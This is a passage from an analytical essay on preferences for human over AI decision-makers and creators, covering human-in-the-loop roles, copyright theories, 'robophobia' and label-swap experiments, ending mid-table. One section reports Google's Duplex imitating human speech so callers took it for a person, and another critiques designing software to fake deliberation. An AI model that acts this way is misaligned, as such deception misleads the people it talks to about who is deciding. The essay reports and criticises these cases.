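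Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is valuable only because it serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. If the aim is to keep judges from being harsh with people unlike themselves, legislators could cap sentences and audit them. This reply works if the aim is restraint, but less well if the point is for citizens to take responsibility for punishing each other, which an audit can't do for them.

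Human judges don't always meet the standard of role reversal either. A citizen who rules on deportations can't be deported, and no adult will stand trial as a child. Defenders can reply that the judge might have been born abroad, or was once a child, but then the reversal is only imagined. The argument is strongest for criminal juries, because ordinary citizens can be either jurors or defendants. It is much weaker for loan applications, because although a bank manager could also be refused a loan, lending isn't a form of self-government.

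### Nine reasons for a person in the loop

The table lists all nine of Crootof and colleagues' reasons, each as a role for the person to play. The right-hand column shows whether the argument for each role depends on better results.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Does it depend on better results? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, fit the decision to the circumstances, counter bias | Yes |
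| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Yes, in emergencies |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision legitimate | No |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected | No |
| Accountability | Bear liability or blame | No |
| Stand-in | Show that something has been done, or represent human values | No |
| Friction | Slow the process down | No, although delay may prevent harm |
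| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | No |
| Interface | Connect the system with its users | Partly, if users then supply better information |

A badly designed combination of human and machine can be worse than either alone, for instance when a biased reviewer undoes the software's consistency or the software's speed leaves the reviewer no time to think. Policymakers who want better results tend to assume instead that a human's strengths will make up for a machine's weaknesses. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

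A role marked "no" in the table can still be criticized. Critics can ask whether the reasons a reviewer gives are the real ones, or whether a reviewer meant to slow decisions down actually does so. The roles can also conflict. A company that hires a reviewer to slow decisions down but pays her by the number of files she closes defeats its own purpose.

Huq accepts that the friction created by requiring human involvement can be valuable. An army might use drones far more often if they could kill without any human action, so keeping an operator might limit their use. He treats this as a reason for a government to design its institutions carefully, not as the basis of an individual right. Similarly, preserving jobs may be good policy, but a rejected claimant cannot demand it for her own sake.

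### When a person only seems to be there

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues ask what happens when a system appears to involve more or less human judgement than it does. Appearance matches reality in an ordinary trial, where everyone can see that a person decides, and in a lottery, where everyone knows that no person does. Problems arise when a system seems to involve human judgement but doesn't, which they call "skeuomorphic humanity". A skeuomorph is a feature that imitates an older object, like the shutter click on a phone camera. The opposite is "faux automation", in which hidden people do work that users credit to a machine.

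In 2018, Google showed its phone assistant Duplex booking a haircut. Duplex paused and said "mm-hmm" so that the person answering would take it for a human. Google later admitted that humans had started about a quarter of Duplex's calls and stepped in on about 15% of the rest.

A false appearance of human judgment can wrong someone even when the decision is correct. Suppose a woman spends an afternoon explaining her circumstances to a benefits clerk, who nods sympathetically but has no power to change anything because software has already correctly refused her claim. She has still been misled into believing that someone weighed her account. Had she known the truth, she could have saved herself the afternoon or looked for someone with the power to help. The public loses something too, because voters who think officials decide these claims have no reason to ask whether they want software to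 do it.

Faux automation causes harm. Users of Expensify, an app for expense reports, thought that software was reading their receipts and were dismayed to learn that contract workers were doing it. Hiding the workers also misdirects complaints. If users of a social network think that an algorithm removed their posts when human moderators did, they will demand less automation, which could make the problem worse.

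Brennan-Marquez and colleagues don't object to every machine that seems human. They think a care robot for elderly people might rightly go on seeming human because it gives comfort. A person with no power over a decision need not deceive anyone either. A nurse, for example, can kindly tell a patient about a prognosis that software produced without pretending that it was hers. The wrong is letting people rely on a human judgement that nobody made.

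### Why a work should need an author

Arguments for requiring a human author are much older than arguments for requiring a human reviewer, and most were not about machines. Suppose Lena asks an image generator for a lighthouse in fog, gets 50 pictures, and picks one without changing it.

Personality theory holds that a work expresses its maker's personality, and that people should control what expresses them. Software has no personality to express, so under this theory a work needs a human author. The theory draws on three German philosophers, who would have disagreed about how to apply it.

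Immanuel Kant argued in a 1785 essay against pirated books that a book is the author's speech to the public, which the publisher delivers on the author's behalf, so a pirate makes the author speak without consent. He didn't extend this argument to pictures, because he regarded an artwork as a thing that anyone who had lawfully acquired a copy could reproduce. On his view, neither Lena nor a painter would have a claim.

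In 1793 Johann Gottlieb Fichte distinguished the printed book, the ideas in it, and the form in which the author expresses them. The buyer owns the paper, and any reader can make the ideas their own, but the form remains the author's because nobody else thinks in exactly the same way. This is close to the American distinction between idea and expression, and it counts against Lena's claim to authorship because she supplied the idea of a foggy lighthouse while the software supplied the form.

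Lena has a stronger claim under G. W. F. Hegel's *Philosophy of Right* (1820). Hegel argues that people give their freedom a place in the world by putting their will into things, which they can do by shaping a thing or just by taking or marking it. Choosing one picture out of 50 is an act of will. But taking a thing makes it one's property, which is much less than a right to stop other people from making copies, so Hegel's account supports Lena's ownership of her file better than it supports copyright.

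Much human work expresses very little personality, which is a problem for personality theory. Copyright in the United States protects washing-machine manuals and most holiday snapshots. Legislators who took the theory seriously would have to exclude these works along with Lena's picture. Selection can express personality when there is enough of it, as when a curator assembles an exhibition from hundreds of photographs, but a single choice reveals very little.

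Incentive theory is more influential in the United States, where the Constitution allows copyright in order to promote progress. Works are expensive to make and cheap to copy, so people would make fewer of them without protection. On this theory, the law should therefore give makers a temporary right to stop copying. This reasoning doesn't require a human author, since a company that builds an image generator also responds to financial incentives. Lena's claim still fails, because her picture took a minute and she would have made it without copyright. Protecting it would restrict everyone else without bringing the public a new picture.

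Incentive theory favours some protection for collections of machine outputs that are expensive to select. A medical publisher might pay doctors for months to find the 500 accurate pictures among 40,000 generated ones, and rivals could copy the collection in an afternoon. This protection needn't depend on authorship. The European Union already gives those who invest substantially in a database a 15-year right against wholesale copying, separate from copyright, whether or not the database has an author.

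A third tradition values art as communication between people. In *What Is Art?* (1898), Leo Tolstoy defined art as one person deliberately passing on feelings they have lived through, so that others come to share them. If software has no experiences, as this argument assumes, it has no feelings to pass on. A work that nobody meant anything by can't be art in Tolstoy's sense, however beautiful it is. Tolstoy's definition also explains why some people lose interest in a moving poem when they learn that no one wrote it.

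People can communicate by choosing something they didn't make. A friend who receives a printed birthday card learns that the sender remembered her, even though the sender didn't write the verse. When Marcel Duchamp submitted a urinal to a New York exhibition in 1917 under the name R. Mutt, a magazine defended him by saying that "He CHOSE it" and that it didn't matter whether he had made it.

Lena communicates only what a choice can convey. If she sends the lighthouse to a grieving friend as a picture that made her think of him, she has told him something true. If she lets him believe she spent a week painting it, he will be grateful for attention she never gave, which is the same wrong the sympathetic clerk committed. The argument gives her a reason to be honest about her part but not a claim to copyright, since people often console each other with poems they neither wrote nor own.

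## The argument that the preference for humans is a prejudice

Arguments from dignity, accountability and communication all give reasons for wanting a person involved. Critics suspect that people often start with a preference for human judges and artists, much as they might favour their own nationality, and look for reasons afterwards.

### Heads in the sand

The suspicion that preferring humans is a prejudice is about as old as AI research. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then replied to nine objections. One, which he called "heads in the sand", was the objection that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so we should hope and believe that machines can't think.

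Turing thought that people seldom say this openly but that it affects most of those who think about the subject. They want to believe humanity is "in some subtle way superior to the rest of creation", and would prefer that superiority to be necessary, because then nothing could take humanity's place. Turing expected the feeling to be strong in intellectual people, who value thinking more than others do. He didn't try to refute the objection, but thought consolation would be more appropriate and suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls.

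This objection gives reasons to wish that machines couldn't think, but no reason to believe that they can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* lists the fears involved: that people would lose their best reason for feeling superior, and that machines might supplant or dominate them. Someone who took these fears seriously might decide not to build thinking machines. But that decision makes sense only if such machines are possible, so the fears can't also be grounds for thinking them impossible.

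Even if Turing's diagnosis is correct, a judge who fears for her job may still be right that software misreads contracts. To show that she is prejudiced, a critic has to show that her reasons are bad, or that she would hold the same view without them. Turing suspected that people who put their heads in the sand would keep their view whatever happened to their reasons, because they "would probably not be interested in any criteria". He also noticed that explaining how a machine does something rarely impresses people, because they find any mechanical method "rather base". Someone with this attitude will treat a machine's failure as proof that it can't think and its success as proof that the task never needed thought.

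### Koivisto's "new humans"

Ida Koivisto, a professor of public law at the University of Helsinki, finds a similar attitude in European legislation. Her 2026 article in the *German Law Journal* starts from a change of vocabulary. Administrative law traditionally gave power to clerks, inspectors and judges because of their appointment, training and professional duties. Rules on AI give tasks to a "human", as in human intervention and human oversight. Koivisto calls them "new humans", whose authority comes from not being machines. According to *Humans as a Legal Technology* (2026), Leiden University's report of a lecture she gave there in April, she regards the new human as a transplant from the language of technology that fits uneasily into law.

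Lawyers already used the word "human" for someone who has rights and matters for her own sake, but rules requiring human involvement treat the human as a means of controlling technology. Koivisto argues that EU policy conflates these two meanings under the slogan of "human-centric" AI, as if having dignity made people the best at protecting it. That is a mistake, just as it would be a mistake to conclude that patients should perform operations because hospitals exist for their sake.

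Koivisto also worries about the politics of contrasting humans with machines. When an office refuses someone's benefits, the division that matters is between the claimant and the state. That contrast groups the claimant with the official, who still has power over her.

Koivisto argues that the law ranks a human deciding alone above software with a human in the loop, and ranks pure automation last. She points out that people in the EU have a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a solely automated decision, but no matching right to avoid a human one, although human officials get tired and hungry, hold prejudices and lose concentration. An official who decides alone answers to the courts but needs no overseer. Finland lets public authorities automate only decisions that involve no case-by-case discretion, which reserves discretion for people whatever technology is available.

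She calls the attitude behind this preference "naïve human exceptionalism", an uncritical reliance on human superiority. She thinks it rests on suspicion of technology and on people's traditional roles, rather than on humans making better decisions. She also thinks legislators imagine an almost superhuman overseer, while the people who do the job have ordinary weaknesses.

Koivisto proposes treating officials and software alike as "legal technology", by which she means any formalised process for producing a legal result, such as an administrative decision. Officials already partly fit this description. The sociologist Max Weber wanted them to work without anger or passion, and legal education and fear of the consequences help keep their private motives in check. The advantage is that a government would have to ask the same questions about both, such as how often they are wrong and who can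 correct them. But an official can also refuse an order that she thinks is wicked, and it is not obvious how to describe that in terms of processes and products. Koivisto acknowledges that reducing people to cogs may have severe ethical problems and leaves the question open.

### Does EU law rank humans first?

Some provisions support Koivisto's argument. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a platform may remove a post automatically but must involve qualified staff if the user complains. The EU's Court of Justice has said that people have a greater need for safeguards when an automated process interferes with their fundamental rights. Koivisto and Sebastian Schwemer discuss both in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025). They warn that trusting fellow humans by default may entrench flawed practices "simply because they are human made" and lead lawmakers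 to overlook well-designed automation.

A strict ranking is harder to find. The Digital Services Act lets software take the first decision, and a person becomes involved only if somebody objects. The exceptions to Article 22 of the GDPR, such as consent, also count against a strict ranking. The AI Act requires human oversight only of high-risk systems. It also bans some practices, but Koivisto accepts that not all of these bans favour human decisions, because some cover things that few humans could do, such as subliminal manipulation.

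The lack of a right to refuse human decisions is also weaker evidence of prejudice than it looks. Until recently somebody had to decide every case, so such a right would have meant refusing decisions altogether. People who suffer from a bad human decision have other protections, including appeals and laws against discrimination, and they can ask a biased judge to step aside. The fairer comparison is with a right to choose software instead of a person, which has become practical for many routine decisions. The GDPR doesn't grant that right, though an applicant who expects a prejudiced loan officer might well want it.

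Even if humans are no better at deciding, there is a reason to treat automation more strictly. A faulty program can repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, as Michigan's did with its fraud accusations, while a careless clerk makes mistakes one file at a time. But this reason supports regular audits at least as well as it supports a reviewer for each case. Koivisto therefore has good support for her claim that legislators prefer to give a person the last word and seldom explain why, but less for treating that preference as a complete ranking or as simply naive.

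### Woods on robophobia

In *Robophobia*, the American law professor Andrew Keane Woods argues that people in general are biased against robots, algorithms and other nonhuman decision-makers, a bias he calls robophobia. He objects that people often choose a human decision over a better automated one, and that this harms humans. He sets aside the question of whether robots deserve fair treatment.

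In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the governor stopped the company's tests. Crashes involving human drivers killed 1,010 people on the state's roads that year without prompting a comparable announcement. Woods is right that the outcry ignored the alternative of human driving, but the death counts aren't directly comparable. Human drivers covered far more miles than Uber's small fleet, so Uber's death rate per mile may have been much higher. Woods does give rates for Tesla, which in 2018 reported one crash or near-crash event per 3.34 million miles with its driver assistance switched on, against one crash per 492,000 miles for American cars generally. But people tend to use the assistance on motorways, where crashes are rarer, and they are supposed to supervise it, so these figures are weak evidence of how safe a car would be driving alone.

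Woods's medical examples are better evidence of a bias, since they include studies in which patients preferred a human provider even after hearing that the human was less effective. He also describes advertisements that an American nurses' union ran in 2014. A robot nurse called FRANK misdiagnoses a man, who loses a leg as a result, and tells him that he is pregnant. A registered nurse then takes over.

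The bias can also make decisions less fair. Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that favoured men and kept using human screeners. Woods found no evidence in the press coverage that the tool was more sexist than the process it replaced. In 2020 Californians voted down a plan to replace cash bail with risk assessments, after opponents called the algorithms racially biased. Woods cites evidence that such tools can greatly reduce the number of people jailed without making the public less safe, and can also reduce racial bias.

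He wants policymakers to ask in every case what the alternative is. The psychologist and legal scholar Dan Simon (2026) gives one answer for the courts in *Can We Trust Humans with Legal Reasoning?* He argues that the main strand of American judicial reasoning violates the norms of principled legal reasoning. His argument lowers the standard that software has to meet, but it doesn't show that any software meets it.

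Woods accepts that people may choose a worse surgeon for themselves. But his character Alfred, who likes the human touch, also takes his child to the human doctor, drives through town although a self-driving car would be safer, and manages a bank's loans by his own instinct rather than its software. These choices put his child, other road users and the bank's stakeholders at greater risk.

One explanation Woods considers is that people are gambling. They accept that the software is better on average but think that only a person might get their case exactly right. He calls this human but hardly sensible, but it can be sensible when only an exact answer is useful. Someone trying to open a safe gains nothing from an adviser who is always one digit out, and would do better with one who is usually far off but occasionally right.

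Woods admits reasons for caution. Automation may help most people while harming a group that has already been treated badly, and it may give the companies that own it too much power. He also thinks trusting machines too much is no better than trusting them too little.

Woods's remedies range from mild to drastic. Journalists could report a self-driving crash alongside the number of crashes that humans caused in the same period. Designers could give users a little control over an algorithm, or have it pause as if it were thinking. Governments could reverse the default, so that robots got taxi licences automatically and humans had to apply for a non-standard one, or they could ban people from making some decisions. He thinks that, for safety, the order of preference should sometimes be a robot alone, then a human alone, then a robot with a human in the loop.

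The pause is a strange remedy for misjudgement, because it wins trust by imitating deliberation that isn't happening. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues criticised that kind of false appearance of human judgement. The reversed default conflicts with Woods's own principle, because assuming without comparison that a robot should do a job is as much a mistake as assuming that a person should. Woods defends the switch as a way to force a debate on the merits, since people already lean towards humans. That could work for taxis, but it is riskier in a courtroom, where a defendant who had to argue for a human judge might have no money for an expert and no access to the software.

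### Is it like speciesism?

Critics of the way people treat animals make a similar accusation. They object to speciesism, which means giving less weight to a being's interests merely because it belongs to another species. The philosopher Peter Singer, who popularized the term in *Animal Liberation* (1975), compared speciesism to racism. In his view, a pig's pain matters as much as a similar human pain because moral weight depends on the ability to suffer, not on species.

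The comparison is most useful as a test of consistency. People sometimes say that animals matter less because they can't reason. Defenders of animals reply that newborn babies can't reason either, so anyone who thinks babies matter fully must have some other reason for ranking animals lower. The same test applies to an office that insists on human reviewers on the grounds that only a person understands a claimant's circumstances. If the office is satisfied with a clerk who approves every score without reading it, understanding isn't its real reason for requiring a human.

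The comparison fails because the victims are different. A pig in a cage suffers because people put a low value on its interests. When a buyer offers 70 instead of 100 for a machine-made picture, the picture doesn't suffer, and there is no good evidence that the software does. Robophobia, as Woods describes it, harms people. It is therefore less like cruelty to animals than like a purchasing manager buying only from firms in her home town, which leaves her customers worse off.

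One can also reject speciesism and still draw a sharp line between living things and machines. Turing thought the typical living thing differs more from the lifeless than man does from other animals. An ethics based on suffering gives a mouse a moral claim that a spreadsheet lacks. But this distinction concerns whose interests count, not who should make decisions, since being able to suffer does not make a mouse able to review loan applications.

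The expert group whose guidelines influenced the AI Act mixed these questions when it based its human-centric approach on the "unique and inalienable moral status" of human beings. Krištofík (2026), in *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the group took this status for granted and defined the human in opposition to the machine from the outset. Its definition mentions other living beings only as part of the "human ecosystem". Krištofík would extend protection to the environment and to non-human actors, and argues that this would protect human values better. The objection is strong for animals, which have interests of their own, but it is much less clear what protecting software for its own sake would achieve.

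The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the comparison with racism. In "The Human Prejudice", an essay published after his death, he argued that people don't have to prove that humans matter more from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. He thought humans could care about each other because they are human, without first finding some superior quality that they share. This is a serious defence of loyalty to other people, but it doesn't show that loyalty to a sick person means sending her to a human doctor who is less accurate than a machine.

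### Two identical canvases

Julia Minarik, a doctoral student in philosophy at the University of Toronto, offers a reply other than loyalty in *Synthetic Disenchantment*, an essay first published on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association on 11 December 2025. She adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Arthur Danto about red squares that look exactly alike. A gallery visitor can find no difference between two canvases. The curator then tells her that a person made one and an image generator made the other. Minarik feels the second lose its value, and she says that this reaction is anthropocentric but not misguided.

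She first argues that an object's history can affect its value. A perfect counterfeit banknote is worth nothing, and a forged painting is less inspired than the original. Creativity depends on history because people who call a work creative are praising its maker for trying something without knowing how it would turn out, choosing the direction herself, and having some insight into why it was worth trying. Viewers can't see any of this and have to reconstruct it from the work, which is why someone who can't play chess can't recognise a brilliant move.

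Minarik grants that some machines may be creative. She gives two reasons for valuing their creativity less.

One reason she gives is that people can learn less from a machine-made image. To take a certain blue-green Polaroid herself, she would need the right camera, cold weather and a bend in the corner of the print. She knows what taking a Polaroid is like, so she can follow another photographer's choices and perhaps use them. An image generator of the kind she describes starts with random noise and removes it step by step, which no person can do. She concedes that the difficulty lies partly in human limits, and that the work may have a value people can't recognize.

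This reason covers fewer cases than Minarik wants it to. She suggests that her view could apply to scientific theories and mathematical proofs, but a student can follow a machine's short proof line by line and then use its method. The Riemann proof fits her account better, since nobody yet understands all of it. Most listeners will also never be able to use a great violinist's technique, yet they don't value her playing any less for that.

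Her other, more fundamental reason is that she thinks people make things as part of a shared project of finding what is valuable and pointing it out to each other, and that they enjoy doing it together. A machine takes no pleasure in what it finds, and people who let it create for them give up some of their power to shape their own world. She leaves open that people might one day accept AI as a member of the community, and adds that a medical breakthrough by AI is still valuable as a medical breakthrough.

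This is a good answer to Woods, who complains that people define the human touch as whatever a robot lacks. Some reasonable preferences have that form. A widow wants the ring her husband gave her and not an exact copy, because she values a connection with him that the copy doesn't have. She can know that the gold is the same, just as the gallery visitor can prefer the human canvas without believing that it is better painted.

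However, the curator's label doesn't always show which canvas belongs to the shared project. Someone who spent a week with an image generator looking for exactly that red, and hung the result because she wanted others to see it, is taking part in the project. A painter who made the other canvas for a hotel chain, as the fortieth that day, may hardly be taking part. Minarik's reason favours works that somebody meant, and the label "human-made" is only a rough guide to those.

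Whether a preference is a prejudice also depends on the role of the person who holds it. A father may treasure his daughter's drawing above every other one in the school, and nobody would call him prejudiced, but if he is judging the school's art competition, he has to put that preference aside. The gallery visitor is likewise free to prefer the human-made painting, but an official deciding a benefits claim or a doctor choosing how to read a scan has to put such preferences aside, as the competition judge does.

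### Telling a prejudice from a considered value

People who hold a prejudice can usually give a reason for it, so a stated reason doesn't rule prejudice out. Researchers can test the reason by varying what it mentions and checking whether the preference changes. Experiments that change only the label, like those of Millet and colleagues, can show that the label matters. To find out whether a reason is sincere, researchers would also have to keep the label the same and vary, for example, the effort or the accuracy.

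| Reason given for preferring a human | What the preference should do if the reason is real |
|---|---|
| Human work takes more effort | Shrink when the person typed one prompt |
| People make fewer mistakes | Switch to software for tasks where software makes fewer |
| A person can understand my case | Disappear when the reviewer spends 12 seconds on it |
| I want something that a person meant | Survive any improvement in the software, but not the news that nobody cared how the work turned out |

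The last row shows why stubbornness alone isn't a sign of prejudice. Someone who wants a letter from her sister is right to still want it when a chatbot can write a better one. But if a patient says she wants the human doctor because he is more accurate, and still wants him after learning that he isn't, her preference didn't depend on the reason she gave.

Someone who prefers a human may have a better reason than the one she gives. Suppose Ruth refuses to let software read her scan because, she says, the doctor knows her, but the doctor who reads scans has never met her and never will. On reflection, Ruth says she couldn't bear to learn from a screen that she had cancer. That is a reason for a person to sit down with her and tell her the result, however the hospital reads the scan. If the hospital promises her that and she still refuses the software, she may have a further reason, such as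 a fear that nobody will answer for a mistake, and the hospital can look into that too. If she keeps producing new reasons as fast as the hospital meets the old ones, and can't name anything that would change her mind, she is much closer to the people Turing thought needed consoling rather than refuting.

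## Experiments that change only the label, human or AI

A researcher randomly assigns people to two groups and shows both the same poem. She tells one group that a poet wrote it and the other that ChatGPT did, and everyone rates it from 1 to 7. Any reliable difference between the groups' ratings must come from the label. Psychologists have run dozens of these experiments on pictures, poems and stories, and most have found that people rate a work lower when it is labelled as AI-made.

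Researchers often report the size of the effect as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, showed 316 Americans a picture generated by Midjourney. Those who read that Mika J. Baker, a fictitious artist born in 1956, had created it rated it 4.93 out of 7 on average, while those who read that AI had created it rated it 4.32, a d of 0.47. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person from the Baker group will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the AI group roughly 63% of the time.

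### What the design leaves open

The design doesn't show why the label matters. A reader may feel threatened by machines, assume that ChatGPT made no effort, or guess that the researchers expect a lower score.

The result also depends on how the label describes the human. "A poet" suggests skill and a famous novelist's name suggests more, while "a participant in a previous study" suggests little. Part of any gap between the results for a famous writer's name and an AI label may come from deference to fame, which would also put an unknown human at a disadvantage.

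Showing both labels to the same person tends to widen the gap in ratings. In one experiment from *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, 119 people rated 28 pictures, half with each label. They rated the AI-labelled pictures lower on everything from colour to emotional force, with an overall d of 0.51. In the next experiment, the researchers split 415 people into groups that each saw one kind of labelling or none, and the differences in colour and complexity were no longer reliable. The AI label still made pictures seem less skilful and less expensive than the same pictures unlabelled. This looks like a penalty for AI rather than a bonus for humans, but the unlabelled group wasn't neutral, because viewers in an earlier test had taken most of the pictures to be human-made.

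### Sixteen experiments on creative writing

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026, *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*) reports the largest test on writing, with 16 preregistered experiments and 27,491 participants. In all but one experiment, participants read a text that ChatGPT had written. Some were told that an AI model wrote it, and others that a person did, usually an anonymous participant in an earlier study.

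In the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, the AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average. A story rated 5.0 when credited to a person would get about 4.7 when credited to AI. The drop is small, but the researchers tried hard to eliminate it and couldn't.

| What the researchers varied | What happened to the AI penalty |
|---|---|
| First-person or third-person narrator | No consistent change |
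| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | Smaller for aliens in one experiment, larger for animals in another |
| Judging the text as art, or for its quality and coherence | No change |
| Reading an article beforehand about AI's emotional or cognitive abilities | No change |
| Giving the AI a name, a gender and other human details | Larger in one experiment, no change in three later ones |
| Saying that a person had used AI as a tool | About the same as for AI alone |

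With this many comparisons, a few odd results will turn up by chance, so Raj and colleagues sensibly repeated the promising ones. In an experiment with 864 participants, giving the AI human traits increased the penalty. The increase didn't reappear when they repeated the experiment with 909 people, or when they tried an even more human description with 908 people.

Weak writing by ChatGPT can't explain the results either. In the last experiment, 1,572 participants read one of five stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022, presumably without help from AI. The AI label also lowered the appeal of these stories, and a label saying that a person had written them with an AI model lowered it by almost exactly the same amount.

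This result is a problem for the view that audiences reward human involvement as such. Copyright examiners treat a work more favorably once a person has added something to it, but these readers judged a work less favorably once a machine had, and the person's involvement did not offset this at all. Readers may assume that "with AI" means the software did all the writing, or any use of AI may spoil a story for them.

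People also give up nothing when they rate a text. In one of the experiments, participants could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another text, and the AI label made no reliable difference to how many did. This is weak evidence of a gap between opinion and action, because the plain AI label didn't reliably lower the appeal ratings in that experiment either. Abel and Johnson give better evidence. Their AI label lowered ratings but not the amount people would pay to keep reading, and participants spent just as long reading the story under either label.

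By contrast, *Art-ificial Intelligence*, a 2023 working paper by the same team, reported no meaningful label effect for short stories and a negative one only for emotionally evocative poems. Raj withdrew the paper in June 2024. The later series deserves more weight because it is much larger and covers more kinds of writing, but its data end in June 2024, and the models and readers' familiarity with them have changed since.

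### When language models are the judges

The French writer Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one story, about an argument on a bus, in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, took 30 of these versions in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the story in the same 30 styles. They asked 556 people which passage in each pair matched the style better. Some people saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped. Thirteen language models did the same task.

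| Labels | People choosing the AI passage | Models choosing the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Shift from correct to swapped | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's passages to those of Queneau, a celebrated stylist. With correct labels, that preference disappeared. The experiment doesn't show whether people were penalising AI or favouring Queneau, because they chose between two passages and either bias would shift their choices in the same direction.

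Queneau's fame may account for part of the shift. The labels read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so only the first named a literary figure. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plainer "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and also with "an award-winning AI" against "a human". The shift was about as large each time, but they ran these checks only on the models, so nobody knows how much of the 13.7-point shift would remain if the people had seen the plain labels.

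The models' results bear on the uniqueness hypothesis because there is no good reason to think a language model feels that its humanity is under threat. All 13 models still showed a stronger bias than the people did, and in a further experiment 14 models rated one another's passages lower when they were labeled as AI. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models picked up the bias from the human writing in their training data. If so, a learned association between "AI" and "inferior" can produce a label effect without any feeling of threat. People may still differ from models in this, but a label effect alone isn't evidence of threat.

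The finding also matters in practice because companies use language models to grade essays and screen job applications. A model, as well as a person, might mark down an applicant who admits to using AI, although these experiments tested only literary style.

### Adding up the experiments

*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025) is a meta-analysis of earlier experiments. Knowing that AI was involved had a small negative effect on how people saw basic features such as colour (six studies) and on feelings such as liking (27 studies). The effect was moderate for judgements of meaning, such as how creative or profound a work seems (26 studies). Results differed so much between studies that de Rooij doubts the bias is a permanent feature of how people respond to art.

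Older participants showed a stronger bias against AI art, and online experiments produced larger effects than those in laboratories and galleries, Dolan (2026) reports in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, an article on a psychology news site. De Rooij told the site that many experiments present AI as an independent artist, which may raise fears of replacement that artists' actual use of the software would not. For example, some participants in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* read that a program "imagines and paints images entirely of its own accord".

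A broader meta-analysis, with output posted under the heading *Descriptive Statistics*, includes medical, financial, legal and entertainment tasks. It combines 440 results from 172 studies with 76,142 people. The average d is −0.21, meaning people respond slightly less favorably to AI than to a human. But the researchers estimate that a new study could plausibly find anything from −1.20 to +0.78, so a preference for AI would not be very surprising.

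*Descriptive Statistics* reports two patterns that count against a general preference for humans. People penalized AI when the alternative was a human expert (−0.27) but not when it was a non-expert (+0.01). A general preference for humans should have favored the non-expert too. The penalty also shrank from −0.42 in studies published between 2015 and 2019 to −0.12 in the most recent group, which runs up to 2023. Creative writing may be an exception to the first pattern, because readers in the 16 experiments preferred even an anonymous stranger to AI.

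### Does a threat to human uniqueness cause the effect?

Millet and colleagues found a larger penalty among people who think only humans can be creative, which fits the uniqueness hypothesis. But they measured that belief and didn't change it, so something else, such as a general dislike of technology, could explain both the belief and the ratings.

Someone who thinks machines can't be creative will also give an AI-labelled painting a low score for creativity just to be consistent, even if she doesn't feel threatened. A drop in how much she likes the painting is better evidence of defensiveness, because her belief about creativity doesn't commit her to disliking it.

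Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Will people embrace AI art?*, came closest to testing threat directly. They told 120 people recruited on a Chinese campus that an illustration company was thinking of buying an AI painting tool. Half read that the tool would ease the workload of the company's artists. The rest read that the company would replace some of the artists if the tool did well. Everyone then compared 40 pairs of pictures. AI had made them all, but one picture in each pair was labelled as an employee's work and the other as AI's.

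Both groups chose the employees' pictures more often, and the threatened group favored them much more strongly. The gap between the groups was very large when people chose the picture they preferred (d = 1.26) and smaller when they chose the more beautiful one (d = 0.48). So a threat can increase the bias. But the threat was to jobs, and people can expect illustrators to lose their jobs without feeling less special as human beings. The comparison group had also read good news about AI, which may have reduced its bias.

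The cover story is also a problem because it led participants to believe that they were helping the company evaluate the tool, so anyone who chose the AI pictures was helping to get the artists sacked. A kind person would pick the employee's picture whatever she thought of it. The smaller effect on beauty fits this explanation, but the threatened group also judged the employees' pictures to be much more delicate, which kindness explains less well.

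One of the 16 writing experiments came closer to threatening people's sense of human uniqueness. Before rating a story, some of its 1,526 participants read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities, others read about its cognitive abilities, and others read about quantum computers or read nothing. If people rate AI writing lower to protect what is special about humans, the article on emotional abilities should have made them harsher, but it made no difference. However, the researchers hadn't designed the articles as a threat and didn't check whether anyone felt threatened. The articles may also have led readers to expect better writing from AI, which would raise ratings and could hide a defensive reaction.

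In two other experiments, Raj and colleagues asked participants directly how much AI threatened human identity, but the answers didn't explain the label effect. Malecki and colleagues found much the same. Participants who saw AI-labelled art felt no greater threat to human identity than those who saw human-labelled art or the 154 people who saw no art. Among the 157 people who saw the AI label, how threatened they felt was not reliably linked to how much they appreciated the picture, though the group could have been too small to reveal a weak link.

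However, Malecki and colleagues cite three studies by Gabbiadini and co-authors in which crediting text, music and artworks to AI made people see AI as a greater threat to human identity. Even if those results hold up, for the hypothesis to be true, that sense of threat must also lower the ratings.

A cleaner experiment might reassure people instead of frightening them. Researchers could tell half the participants about something machines apparently can't do, such as keeping a promise that requires personal sacrifice, and tell the other half nothing. This information wouldn't bear on how well AI writes poems or whether poets will keep their jobs, so if the reassured group then marked an AI-labelled poem down less, it would be good evidence that the penalty protects a belief in human uniqueness.

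### What else could explain it

The rival explanations differ over when the penalty should shrink.

| Explanation | The penalty should be smallest when |
|---|---|
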